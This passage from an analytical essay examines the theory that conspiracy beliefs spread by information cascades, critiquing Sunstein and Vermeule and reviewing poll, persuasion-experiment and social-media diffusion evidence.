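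## The argument that conspiracy theories spread by cascade

In August 2004, a poll found that 49 percent of New York City residents believed US officials had known the September 11 attacks were coming and consciously failed to act. In another poll two years later, 16 percent of respondents thought it likely that secretly planted explosives had helped to bring down the twin towers. *Conspiracy Theories* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2009) began with figures like these and made the best-known case that such beliefs spread by cascade.

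They limit their argument to conspiracy theories that are false, harmful and unjustified. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people who believe these theories are not mentally ill.
2. They have few sources of relevant information, and much of what they hear is wrong.
3. Since they can't check the facts themselves, they reasonably follow what the people around them seem to believe.
4. Social pressure, vivid events, strong emotions and discussion among like-minded people strengthen the belief, and doubters leave the group.
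5. False theories can therefore take hold among people who reason sensibly from what they have heard.

### Sane people with few sources

Polls are the main evidence that most believers are sane. In seven Muslim countries, 78 percent of respondents said they did not believe Arabs had carried out the attacks, and no mental illness is that common. The point holds even if polls exaggerate belief, as the 2006 poll may have. In that poll, 36 percent agreed that federal officials either took part in the attacks or took no action to stop them, but someone who only thought officials were incompetent could have agreed with that.

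The idea that believers have few sources comes from the political scientist Russell Hardin's essay *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism* (2002). According to *Politics' 'crippled epistemology'* (2012), a column about the essay in the Bend Bulletin newspaper, Hardin thought many extremists were sane and reasonably well educated but listened only to each other.

This describes a small sect better than it describes half of New Yorkers. The high poll figures that count against mental illness as an explanation also count against isolation, because New Yorkers had plenty of newspapers and television channels. Most of those who suspected their government must have heard the official account and disbelieved at least part of it. Sunstein and Vermeule concede in a footnote that many extremists have seen a lot of information on various sides.

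*The Fragile Epistemology of Fanaticism* (2019) argues that having few sources does not make fanatical beliefs rational, because rationality also depends on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own thinking is. For example, someone who believes a theory about the twin towers and learns that nearly all structural engineers reject it has reason to doubt their own judgement, even if they can't follow the engineering.

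A believer could reply that the engineers are lying or afraid. The disagreement is then about whom to trust, and the number of sources hardly matters. Michael Baurmann's *Rational Fundamentalism*, which Sunstein and Vermeule cite in support, starts from the principle that people get almost all their knowledge from others, so the quality of their beliefs depends on what those others know. This applies both to someone who reads one newspaper and to someone who reads ten but believes none of them.

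### Andrews, Barnes and Charleton

Sunstein and Vermeule illustrate the cascade with a group discussing who was to blame for some deaths. Andrews speaks first and suggests a conspiracy of powerful people. Barnes agrees if her own information points the same way, and if it doesn't, she might toss a coin. Charleton has limited information suggesting that both are probably wrong, but he assumes they had evidence for their view and goes along with them.

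This is the simplest cascade model, with ties decided by a coin toss. If private signals are right 60 percent of the time and everyone starts at even odds, an observer who hears Andrews and Barnes endorse the theory gives it a 63 percent chance of being true. Charleton's contrary signal lowers his estimate to 53 percent, which is still just above half, so he endorses the theory too.

Few people would start at even odds on whether their government had blown up the twin towers. If everyone starts at 10 percent, a favourable signal raises Andrews's estimate to only 14 percent, so he says the theory is false. Everyone after him does the same, and the group is in a cascade of disbelief from the start. Andrews would endorse the theory only if he got a favourable signal that was right more than 90 percent of the time. Weak evidence can therefore start a cascade of belief only among people who already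 find the theory about as likely as not.

Sunstein and Vermeule partly recognise this. They call earlier beliefs "a key to the success or failure of conspiracy theories", and say that most Americans would have to give up many other opinions to believe their government attacked them, while many people in Islamic countries would not have to. But if earlier beliefs determine which groups accept a theory, the order in which people happened to speak explains much less.

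The example also depends on Charleton thinking that Andrews had some evidence. Sunstein and Vermeule say the cascade can begin even if Andrews was only speculating. But they also say speculation is inevitable after a disaster. A careful listener who knew that would give an early guess very little weight.

Their real-world example is the belief that government laboratories created the AIDS virus. They say cascades produced this and other views about AIDS, but they don't document who persuaded whom or identify anyone who set aside doubts because others believed.

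### Other ways a group can come to agree

Some processes thought to strengthen a cascade could produce agreement without one. Sunstein and Vermeule cite research showing that people are more likely to pass on an urban legend, such as a story about a rat in a soda bottle, when it provokes strong emotions like disgust. A frightening story about a plot might spread for the same reason, even if nobody cared how many others believed it.

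Discussion can also make a group more extreme. In one study, French participants trusted American intentions on foreign aid much less after talking to one another. They may have copied each other, but they may also have heard new arguments, most of which would have favoured the view they already leaned towards.

Agreement can even grow without anyone changing their mind. If a group has 60 believers and 40 doubters, and 30 of the doubters get fed up and leave, the share of believers rises from 60 to 86 percent. A researcher who surveyed the group before and after could mistake this for persuasion. Tracking the same individuals, including those who left, would avoid this error.

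### Fragile cascades and self-sealing theories

The biggest difficulty is that information cascades should be easy to break, but Sunstein and Vermeule describe conspiracy theories as "self-sealing", meaning that believers can explain away contrary evidence as the work of the conspirators. After September 11, some people claimed that no plane had hit the Pentagon. Other conspiracy theorists came to accept that American Airlines Flight 77 had hit it, but decided that the government had invented the no-plane theory to make them all look foolish. When the magazine *Popular Mechanics* published a rebuttal, believers pointed out that one of its reporters, Ben Chertoff, shared a surname with the Secretary of Homeland Security. The two may have been distant relatives but had never met.

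Sunstein and Vermeule say that a government can correct beliefs more easily than conspiracy theories when those beliefs rest on a social consensus that is "fragile and easily 'tipped'". Their source for the fragility of genuine consensus is an essay on informational cascades by David Hirshleifer, one of the economists who developed the theory. So here they contrast conspiracy theories with cascades, but a few pages later they explain conspiracy theories as cascades.

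They try to combine the two ideas in their conclusion by describing conspiracy cascades as unusually well insulated. This might work, but the insulation has to come from something other than the cascade, and there are three possible sources.

Isolation is the simplest explanation. A group cut off from outsiders could stay wrong for years because the news that could break the cascade never reaches it. This would still be an information cascade, and it should collapse soon after credible news gets in. Isolation is plausible in a country without a free press, but it cannot explain the Flight 77 case, since the believers had heard the contrary evidence and some accepted it.

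Distrust is a better explanation in that case. *Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2014) gives the example of an official who strongly denies a report of corruption. Supporters believe the denial, while critics take it as a sign of desperation. Both reactions may be reasonable, given what each group already thinks of the official.

Suppose a guilty government would deny a plot 90 percent of the time, but an innocent one would deny it only half the time because the story might seem too silly to answer. A denial is then 1.8 times as likely if the plot is real, so it should raise a person's confidence in the plot from 69 percent to 80 percent. Silence is five times as likely if the government is innocent, so it should lower that confidence from 69 percent to 31 percent. People who treat both denial and silence as signs of guilt are therefore making a mistake, however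 little they trust the government. Sunstein and Vermeule say that promoters of conspiracy theories draw sinister conclusions from official silence.

In Glaeser and Sunstein's model, a message can backfire only if listeners suspect that the sender has something to gain. This may be why believers tried to connect *Popular Mechanics* to the government. A completely distrustful person can dismiss anything an outsider says. But *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, by the philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano, argues that expecting conspirators to plant some false evidence can't justify rejecting all contrary evidence.

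Distrust can protect a belief whether someone adopted it in a cascade or reached it alone. To find out whether other people's beliefs matter, researchers would have to compare people who distrust the government equally but whose friends believe different things.

The remaining candidate is double counting. In *Extremism and Social Learning*, Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) describe people as "Credulous Bayesians", who give others' statements too much weight when the speakers share a source, belong to an unrepresentative group, or are seeking approval or trying to manipulate their listeners. If each signal is right 60 percent of the time, someone who counts ten believers in a cascade as ten separate signals is still 94 percent sure of the belief after three contrary reports. A careful observer would be 40 percent sure.

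| What protects the theory | Is it still an information cascade? | What should weaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Yes | Credible news from outside |
| Distrust of outsiders | Possibly, but people could hold the belief without a crowd | Doubts from someone the believers trust |
| Double counting | Not once contrary news makes following the crowd a mistake | Learning that most believers relied on the same source |

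Double counting removes the fragility that was supposed to distinguish cascades from other kinds of agreement. It also can't explain by itself why conspiracy theories spread. Most people in a free country hear far more people reject these theories than accept them, so a person who counted every voice as separate evidence would end up agreeing with the majority.

Believers can still be persuaded. Sunstein and Vermeule call self-sealing "a matter of degree", and the people who gave up the no-plane theory did so in response to witnesses and physical evidence, though they still believed that the government was hiding something. Their belief in that detail may have been fragile in the way the cascade model predicts, while their more general distrust was not.

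### Why would anyone follow a minority?

Many conspiracy theories contradict what most people say, so believers can't simply be following the largest crowd. The usual reply is that believers follow their own friends or online community, in a local cascade like those Kuran and Sunstein described.

In the simple model, a local cascade in favour of a conspiracy theory can survive only if the people in it don't know what outsiders think, or have some reason to trust them less. Suppose a dozen friends are in a cascade in favour of a theory and a million strangers are in a cascade against it. If signals are equally reliable everywhere, each cascade contains about as much evidence as two private signals, despite the difference in size. Someone who knows about both should therefore give the theory even odds and go by their own evidence, which ends the local cascade.

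Some evidence suggests that believers misjudge how many people agree with them. Pennycook reports in *Overconfidently Conspiratorial* that conspiracy beliefs were the majority view on only 12 percent of 150 questions, but believers thought they were in the majority 93 percent of the time. If they were judging everyone by their friends, this would support the local explanation. But people may instead form a belief first and then assume that others share it, so that the belief causes the misjudgement. The participants came from online survey platforms, which may miss the most isolated believers, according to PsyPost's *conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities*.

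In *If they believe, then so shall I*, British participants were more likely to believe conspiracy theories if they thought members of their own group did, but not if they thought members of an outside group did. A local cascade would produce this pattern, and so would people choosing like-minded friends or adopting a view to show which side they are on.

Other believers know that they are outnumbered. *Discordant knowing* (2024) studies people who feel certain of something while thinking that most others disagree, and finds this more common among antivaccine fanatics than among non-fanatics. Such believers could still be following a smaller group, but not knowing what the majority thinks can't explain their belief.

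Researchers could test the local explanation by telling believers what most people think and, separately, what most members of their own community say when asked anonymously. If believers are following their community, learning that many of its members privately have doubts should affect them much more than a national poll.

### Evidence that believers cite

Believers tend to defend a theory with details that the official account supposedly can't explain, and rarely by saying how many others accept it. Napolitano mentions YouTube videos that list long series of coincidences. The French author Thierry Meyssan claimed in a bestseller that a missile had struck the Pentagon, and a book by Mathias Broeckers on September 11 sold more than 100,000 copies in Germany.

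Someone who is convinced by reading such a book is responding to its arguments, however bad they are, so a million such readers would be a herd but not a cascade.

Munro, in *Conspiracy Theories, Epistemic Self-Identity, and Epistemic Territory*, examines believers who say they have relied on nobody else and who trace their views to their own senses and to what they regard as authoritative first-hand observations. If that account is accurate, they are acting on private signals, which they may have badly misread, whereas people in a cascade set their private signals aside and follow others.

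But people don't always know why they believe something. Someone may accept a theory because several friends do, then look for documents to defend it. Friends can also influence which videos a person watches, just as download counts in the Music Lab influenced which songs people tried. If a hundred videos repeat the same three coincidences, a viewer may count each one many times.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing people the same video and telling some of them that most viewers found it convincing and others that few did. If only the video's arguments persuade people, the two groups should end up about equally convinced. If the groups differ, the experimenter could then show people the friends' verdicts without the video, to see whether the verdicts alone would lead them to adopt the theory.

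### Coady's criticism

The philosopher David Coady objects to how Sunstein and Vermeule use the term "conspiracy theory". Their definition covers true theories as well as false ones. They give examples of true ones: Republican officials bugged the Democrats' offices at the Watergate, the CIA gave people LSD in a programme called MKULTRA, and senior US defence officials proposed Operation Northwoods, a plan to stage acts of terrorism and blame Cuba.

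But Sunstein and Vermeule then write that conspiracy theories are "a subset of the larger category of false beliefs". Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, accuses them of switching between the broad meaning and a much narrower one. Coady imagines how referees would react to a paper called "Scientific Theories: Causes and Cures" that discussed only bad science.

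The charge is partly unfair. The disputed sentence comes just after they restrict the discussion to false and harmful theories, so its meaning is reasonably clear. They also explain the restriction, although Coady says they never do. They want to know how officials might undermine such theories, and they think officials should not generally undermine true ones.

Still, the shift matters when they treat resistance to official denials as a fault particular to conspiracy theories. The Nixon White House denied involvement in the Watergate break-in, and people who kept suspecting the White House were right. In *Genuine Generalism*, Thorpe and Kallestrup argue that, as the debate stands, philosophers who judge conspiracy theories as a class and those who insist on judging each one separately are merely using the term "conspiracy theory" differently.

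The restriction also creates a selection problem like the one with Kuran and Sunstein's scares, because a researcher who collects only false beliefs will find only the cascades that produced them. If true and false suspicions spread in the same way, copying might explain why people came to agree, but it would not explain why they were wrong.

Coady also disputes the claim that governments in open societies rarely keep secrets for long. Sunstein and Vermeule support it with two examples, the Bush administration's spying without court orders and the CIA's secret prisons, but both stayed hidden for years. Exposed plots can't show how many others remain secret. Coady adds COINTELPRO, an FBI programme to infiltrate and discredit left-wing organisations, which came to light only because activists burgled an FBI office.

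### Cognitive infiltration

If believers are isolated, the obvious remedy is to get other information to them. Public rebuttals may fail because believers distrust the government, and rebutting a theory can suggest to everyone else that it is popular or plausible. Sunstein and Vermeule think governments can reduce the second problem by rebutting more theories, so that no single one stands out.

But their main proposal is "cognitive infiltration" of extremist groups. Government agents or their allies would join chat rooms, social networks or meetings and raise doubts about a theory's facts and logic. Some would say who they worked for, as State Department officials had already done on radical Islamist websites. Others would take part anonymously or under false identities.

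Coady points out that this would be a secret government plot to stop people believing in secret government plots. By Sunstein and Vermeule's own reasoning about open societies, believers would probably discover it, and they would then have good evidence for their suspicions. Coady worries more that officials would be secretly manipulating public opinion, which Coady considers immoral and which appears to break American laws against covert propaganda. *Is Infiltration of “Extremist Groups” Justified?* (2010) says that everyone should find it appalling.

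Sunstein and Vermeule accept that exposing infiltrators might entrench a theory and lead members to suspect anyone who expressed doubts. They add that this suspicion could be useful, because it would make it harder for the group to recruit and organise. But it would also make the group harder to persuade. Suppose each genuine member reports a private signal that is right 60 percent of the time. Two doubts are then enough to bring an observer who was 69 percent sure of the theory to even odds. If the observer thinks each speaker has an even chance of being an agent who always expresses doubt, it takes about six, so exposing an infiltrator would help protect the theory from sincere doubters.

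In his 2014 book *Conspiracy Theories and Other Dangerous Ideas*, Sunstein treats infiltration as one of several possible responses and says that it must comply with domestic law. In the same year, Glaeser and Sunstein suggest a more open approach that uses "surprising validators", people whom believers already trust and who would not be expected to side with the critics. An example would be a well-known sceptic of the official account of September 11 who publicly explained why the towers had fallen without explosives. Such a person needs no false identity, but the government can't simply appoint one, and believers may stop trusting validators once they speak.

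## Evidence on how conspiracy beliefs spread and last

Sunstein and Vermeule explained conspiracy theories as cascades without tracing how a real theory spread from person to person. Researchers have since made theories look more popular than people expected, repeated old polls to see whether belief has grown, measured how sure believers are, argued with them, and mapped how posts travel online. The results show that people learn from one another's views, but there is little sign of anyone ignoring private evidence to follow a crowd.

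### Making a theory look popular

Orticio, Martí and Kidd (2022), in *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, tested whether people find a claim more plausible when more people seem to believe it. In two online experiments, 608 American adults judged 30 claims, most of them false or unsupported, such as that the earth is flat or that the US government planned the September 11 attacks. For each claim, they estimated the chance that it was true, from 0 to 100, and how many people in a hundred believed it.

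They then judged the same claims again in a different order, but first saw how many of ten survey respondents believed each one. For half the claims, this number roughly matched the participant's own guess. For the others it was about 40 percentage points higher, so a participant who had guessed that 19% of people believed a claim would see that six of the ten respondents did.

| Average change, in points out of 100 | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
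|---|---|---|
| Guessed number of believers, after a higher figure | +21.0 | +25.6 |
| Guessed number of believers, after a matching figure | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| Own belief, after a higher figure | +5.4 | +6.6 |
| Own belief, after a matching figure | +0.5 | +1.2 |

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that the figures were part of a memory test, to reduce the pressure to change their answers. The effect was similar, at roughly five points. Most participants were very sceptical at the start. In an earlier report on the first experiment, *Beliefs are most swayed by social prevalence under uncertainty* (2021), the same researchers gave the median starting belief as 7 percent and found a significant effect for 27 of the 30 claims.

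Orticio and colleagues regard this as reasonable inference. People who cannot check a claim themselves treat its popularity as a clue and weigh it against what they already know. Participants' beliefs changed more when the figures surprised them more and when they had been less certain at first. They also raised their guesses by much less than the full 40 points, which suggests they treated ten strangers as a small sample.

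The finding about certainty supports this account less than it seems to. Under Bayes' rule, a clue that multiplies the odds by 1.5 moves a person from 50 to 60 percent, but only from 3 to 4.4 percent. People near the bottom of the scale should therefore move less even if they trust the clue just as much. People who simply like to agree with others might also move more when they have no firm view. Fear of disapproval is an unlikely explanation, because the participants had no contact with the ten respondents.

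A five-point rise from a starting belief of 10 percent is about what one private signal that is right 60 percent of the time would produce. This is social learning but far from an information cascade, because the participants' answers still depended mostly on what they had thought beforehand.

The effect also looks too weak to sustain itself. Each extra point of perceived popularity raised belief by about a fifth of a point. Suppose news raises belief in a theory by 10 points, and everyone notices the rise. Belief then goes up by another 2 points, then by 0.4, and so on, for a total rise of 12.5. Perceived popularity has increased the effect of the news by a quarter. For belief to keep growing without further news, people would have to respond five times as strongly.

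People might respond more strongly outside the experiment, since a viral post can show thousands of likes and people may trust their friends more than ten strangers. Orticio and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms hide the counts on false posts. The experiments also provide little evidence about committed believers, because the researchers left out every answer from a participant who had rated an unsupported claim above 60 percent, which left no room to add 40 points. This removed about one answer in seven.

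### Do conspiracy theories surge and collapse?

If many conspiracy theories were cascades, polls should sometimes show belief spreading quickly, then collapsing after modest news. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) repeated old American poll questions in their original words. The gap between polls ranged from seven months to 55 years.

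By their count, belief rose significantly for seven of 46 theories and related false claims, fell for 17, and did not clearly change for 22. In their conclusion they also report 13 increases out of 52, which does not match their tables. The only significant rise among 35 comparisons between 2016 and 2018 in six European countries was in Holocaust denial in Sweden, which went from 1 to 3 percent.

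| Claim | Earlier poll | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person was involved in killing President Kennedy | 50% (1966) | 56% |
| The government faked the moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% |
| US officials planned the September 11 attacks | 19% (2011) | 19% |
| President Roosevelt knew that Japan would bomb Pearl Harbor | 31% (1991) | 19% |
| Police conspired to frame O.J. Simpson | 34% (1995) | 11% |
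| Martin Luther King's murder was part of a larger conspiracy | 59% (1981) | 33% |
| Ronald Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran to delay the release of American hostages | 43% (1991) | 12% |

Belief in the last of these fell by 31 points in 30 years, more than for any other theory. Two polls are not enough to tell whether it fell suddenly or by about one point a year. Many people in the 2021 poll were also children in 1991 or not yet born. They may never have adopted the theory, so support could have shrunk even if no believer changed their mind.

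Two polls can miss much of how opinion changes over time. The table shows a small rise on the Kennedy question, but Gallup's repeated polls over sixty years show a different pattern.

| Year of Gallup poll | Share who thought others were involved |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 50% |
| 1976 | 81% |
| 1983 | 74% |
| 2001 | 81% |
| 2013 | 61% |
| 2023 | 65% |

A cascade could have produced the 31-point rise in ten years, but so could new information. In those years Americans learned about Watergate and CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, and television audiences saw film of the shooting for the first time. This gave people new reasons to be suspicious, whatever their neighbours thought.

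Once established, the belief was not fragile. In 1979 a congressional committee concluded that there had probably been a conspiracy, largely because a sound recording seemed to capture a second gunman firing. A National Academy of Sciences panel rejected that interpretation in 1982, but the following year nearly three-quarters of Americans still thought more than one person was involved. Most of them had believed it before the committee reported, so the recording can hardly have been their reason.

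Belief in more recent theories has changed less. In March 2020, 31 percent of Americans agreed that powerful people had purposely created and released the coronavirus. The figure was 27 percent in June and 29 percent in May 2021, even though politicians and journalists had spent the previous month discussing whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory. QAnon's followers believe that a government insider sent them secret messages about Donald Trump's war on a sex-trafficking elite. The share of Americans who called themselves believers was 5 percent in 2019 and 6 percent in 2021, although news reports described rapid growth.

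These polls began too late to rule out a cascade. By March 2020, almost a third of adults believed a conspiracy theory about a virus that hardly anyone had heard of three months earlier, so the belief must have spread very fast before the first poll. People may have copied one another in those weeks, or they may already have been inclined to suspect a plot and believed in this one as soon as they heard of it.

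Pollsters could help separate these explanations by asking people frequently, in the first weeks of a new conspiracy theory, whether they have heard of it and whether they believe it. If people copy one another, the share of believers among those who have heard the theory should grow as believers become more visible. If people's existing outlook determines whether they believe it, that share should stay about the same as more people hear the theory.

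One item in the polls comes close to a control group. Researchers invented a theory that the government was requiring compact fluorescent light bulbs because their light makes people more obedient. As far as Uscinski and colleagues know, it never spread among the public, so respondents had no believers to follow. Eleven percent agreed with it in 2011 and 12 percent in 2021. About as many believed in 2021 that the government puts fluoride in water for sinister reasons, a theory that has circulated for decades.

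Some people may have agreed with a statement carelessly or because it sounded like something they already thought, so a tenth of the population can agree with a theory in a poll without anyone having copied anyone else. General suspicion predicts agreement well. The most suspicious third of Americans, as measured by four questions about whether secret groups run the country, accepted an average of 14 theories in the 2021 poll, while the least suspicious third accepted four.

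Stable support does not disprove cascades, since a cascade can last for years if nothing disturbs it. National support can also stay at 19 percent while individuals change their minds, if a million people take up a theory and another million drop it. These polls questioned different people each time, so they could not track such changes. But the polls are evidence against the idea that conspiracy theories in general are spreading rapidly through the public.

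Uscinski (2026), in *Uscinski Lecture Full Transcript*, still describes most conspiracy beliefs as stable. Over the past decade, however, the correlation between a conspiratorial outlook and support for political violence has risen from about 0.1 to about 0.4. Each attitude used to account for about 1 percent of the variation in the other and now accounts for about 16 percent. The correlation can rise without either attitude becoming more common, if the same people increasingly hold both.

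The polling firm Change Research reported in *Beyond the Fringe* (2025) that some conspiracy theories had majority support in an August 2025 survey of American voters. A single poll cannot show that support has risen, and such majorities are not new. In March 2020, 55 percent of Americans surveyed by Uscinski's team said that the richest 1 percent control the government and the economy for their own benefit.

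### How sure believers are

In the rational cascade model, people who follow others on weak evidence stay only moderately confident, however large the crowd. Conspiracy believers appear to be more confident than that, at least in their own abilities. In eight studies of 4,181 US adults, Pennycook and two colleagues found that believers consistently overestimated how well they had done on cognitive tests. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for analytic thinking, narcissism and the need to feel unique.

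People can overrate their own ability without being certain of a theory, so this does not directly contradict the model. But overconfidence does make believers unlikely to join a cascade. Suppose private signals are right 60 percent of the time, but one person thinks their own is right 80 percent of the time. That person gives it as much weight as three or four of other people's signals, and will go against it only when at least four more of those signals oppose it than support it. Overconfident people may still reach a false belief by misreading their own evidence.

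Believers' mistaken idea that most people agree with them, described earlier, is easier to connect with herding. They overestimated agreement more than fourfold. According to Slashdot's *Conspiracy Theorists Don't Realize They're On the Fringe*, 8 percent of participants believed the Sandy Hook school shooting was staged, and these believers guessed that 61 percent of people agreed.

Such a mistake could make someone very confident. If someone wrongly thinks that 61 people believe a theory and 39 don't, and naively treats their views as a hundred independent signals, each right 60 percent of the time, the odds in favour of the theory come to more than 7,000 to one.

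But believers may have held the belief before they overestimated how many others shared it, and Pennycook found the largest overestimates among the most overconfident believers. Believers are also not the only people who misjudge how popular conspiracy theories are. In all three samples in *If they believe, then so shall I*, which included students, parents and other members of the British public, participants overestimated how much others believed conspiracy theories.

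Telling believers the true figure would help show which comes first. Learning that 8 percent agree, rather than 61 percent, would lower belief by about 11 points at the rate Orticio and colleagues found. This is a rough guess because their rate comes mainly from people who already doubted the claims.

### Arguing with believers

Another way to test a belief's fragility is to give believers good evidence against it. General rebuttals often miss the particular details that persuaded someone. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Pennycook and David Rand addressed this problem by having an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each person individually.

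More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A language model then replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Beliefs changed much less in a control group that discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

A drop of a fifth takes someone who starts at 80 percent to 64 percent, as would two contrary signals that are each right 60 percent of the time. The conversation contained much more detail than two weak signals, so the participants may have given it less weight than it deserved. Still, they did not treat all contrary evidence as part of the plot, as the self-sealing argument implies they would. About a quarter of them ended up below the middle of the scale, and so no longer thought the theory more likely than not.

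Follow-up experiments suggest that the conversations persuaded people mainly through facts. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that the model no longer persuaded people when it could not use factual evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

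*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory talked to a language model that argued either for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

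The fall in belief is consistent with a cascade, because people in a cascade should respond to new evidence. But the conversations involved no crowd, and a single source offering arguments was enough to weaken or create a belief. That result is at least as consistent with people being persuaded by a theory's content as with people following their friends.

The drop in belief also lasted until the two-month follow-up, although participants had gone back to the same friends, forums and videos as before. If regular contact with other believers mainly sustained the belief, some of what was lost should have returned. However, two months may be too short for that, and the sample consisted of people willing to discuss their beliefs in a university study. Most of the original belief also remained after the conversation, and the experiments do not show what it rested on.

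A direct test for herding would randomly split believers into two groups, giving one group evidence against the theory and telling the other that most of the theory's supporters got it from the same source. The second message should substantially weaken belief only among people who had treated those supporters' views as independent evidence.

### What a reshare tree records

The online "cascades" that data scientists study are records of who passed a post to whom. Such a record is also called a reshare tree, because it starts with the original post and branches each time somebody shares it. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, define a rumour cascade as an unbroken chain of retweets with a single origin.

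Suppose Ann posts a story about a secret plot and ten of her followers share it. One believes it because Ann does, which may be herding. Three already believed it, four find it funny, and two want their friends to see how foolish it is. All ten shares appear as identical branches in the sharing tree, which records that the followers saw the post and shared it, but not what they believed or what private evidence they had about the plot.

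A tree also leaves out everyone who saw the post and didn't share it. If 10,000 people read Ann's post and 9,990 didn't pass it on, some of them may have held back because they thought it was false. A real cascade might also leave no tree. For example, a hundred people could each adopt a belief because their friends hold it, without ever posting about it.

Even the shape of a tree can be uncertain, because several platforms, including Twitter (now X), credit every reshare to the original poster, and researchers have to infer the route. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that these reconstructions rely on many assumptions and that larger trees leave more room for error.

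Researchers distinguish two ways that things spread through a network. In simple contagion, each exposure has an independent chance of passing something on, as with a cold. If that chance is 10 percent, a person has a 19 percent chance of sharing a post after seeing it twice and 27 percent after seeing it three times. In complex contagion, people act only after encouragement from several others. Someone might ignore a rumour from one or two friends but repeat it once a third has mentioned it.

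Complex contagion resembles herding more closely, and a local cascade could produce it. But fear of standing out, as in Kuran's threshold model, or a wish to join in a joke could also produce it. Even if we know that someone waited for three friends to go first, we can't tell what they learned from them.

There is some evidence that influence fades as a post travels. *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* (Liang, 2021), a study of retweets, found that contagion mattered less, and similarity between users mattered more, further from the original post. People many steps away may therefore be sharing the post mainly because they have the same interests as the person they got it from.

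### Why false news travels further

Vosoughi and colleagues studied about 126,000 reshare trees from Twitter, dating from 2006 to 2017 and involving around three million people. Each tree carried a story that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the most widespread 1 percent of false ones commonly reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

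After allowing for differences between the original posters, the researchers found that people were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Influential accounts did not explain why false stories spread more, because the people who spread them had fewer followers on average and were less active. Automated accounts did not explain it either, because removing them left the main results unchanged.

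A modest difference of this kind can have a large effect. If each share of a true story leads to an average of 0.5 further shares, the average tree has two people, including the original poster. Raising that rate by 70 percent, to 0.85, increases the average to nearly seven. The difference grows with each step from the original post, and at the tenth step the more shareable story has about 200 times as many shares on average.

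Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false stories differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and drew replies expressing more surprise and disgust. They suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that people share false news because it is new to them. If they are right, people are responding to the story itself rather than to the number of others sharing it.

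Fact-checkers may pick unusual stories, so the researchers had three students investigate a separate set of more than 13,000 trees that no organisation had checked. The results were nearly identical. The study is less informative about conspiracy theories, because it divided stories by whether they were true rather than by whether they alleged a secret plot.

The study appeared to show that false stories also spread differently, passing from person to person through long chains. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) pointed out that larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever their content. When they compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, almost all the differences in shape disappeared.

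False news seems to spread in much the same way as true news, but each exposure is more likely to lead to another share. Stanford News (2021) summed up the finding under the heading "Fake is infectious". Warning people about stories that have passed through long chains would therefore do little to single out the false ones.

The result also removes a possible argument for herding. If people had followed the crowd on false stories but judged true ones for themselves, trees of the same size might well have had different shapes. The shapes did not differ, but people may still have followed the crowd equally on both kinds of story.

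### Conspiracy talk on Reddit

Conspiracy theories did look different in a study of Reddit, a website of discussion forums. In *Conspiracy vs science*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared about 730,000 posts from a conspiracy forum with a similar number from a science forum. They drew a tree for each post, with each comment branching from the post or comment it answers.

| | Conspiracy forum | Science forum |
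|---|---|---|
| Posts with no comments | about 29% | nearly 60% |
| Trees with more than 10 posts and comments | over 24% | under 9% |
| Trees with more than 1,000 | 0.035% | 0.264% |
| Trees more than five replies deep | over 15% | under 5% |

Conspiracy posts were more likely than science posts to start a conversation, but the largest discussions were more often about science. Among discussions of equal size, the conspiracy ones tended to have longer chains of replies. In one pair of discussions with 150 posts and comments each, the longest chain was 16 replies in the conspiracy discussion and five in the science one.

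This difference, unlike the one on Twitter, remains when size is held constant. But comments resemble a cascade even less than retweets do. Two people who disagree about a theory can produce a long chain by replying to each other, so depth may reflect argument rather than agreement. Zhang and colleagues also accept that the two forums may have different customs about what people post.

Subject matter distinguished the conspiracy forum from the science forum better than the pattern of discussion did. Given one post from each, a program using only the topics would pick out the conspiracy post about 85 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for a program using only the size, shape and duration of the discussion. The conspiracy forum also depended less on its most active users. When the researchers removed the best-connected people from each network of comments, the science network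 broke into separate pieces sooner. This gives little support to the idea that a few leaders start conspiracy talk and everyone else follows.

None of this shows whether people became believers by joining the forum or joined because they were already inclined to believe. *Pathways to conspiracy* (Klein, Clutton and Dunn, 2019) compared Reddit users' posts from before they first took part in the conspiracy forum with posts by other users who were active in the same places at the same time. The future members already differed in their language and in the other forums they visited. Some of the similarity between members therefore existed before they could have influenced one another there, although they may have influenced one another elsewhere on the site.

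## Explanations from content, trusted sources and group loyalty

Future members of Reddit's conspiracy forum differed from other users before they joined, so the influence of other members can't fully explain what they came to believe. Several other explanations depend little on how many people visibly believe a theory. People may accept a theory because the story is gripping, someone they trust vouches for it, their own side believes it, or they already suspect that powerful people lie.

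### Stories that survive retelling

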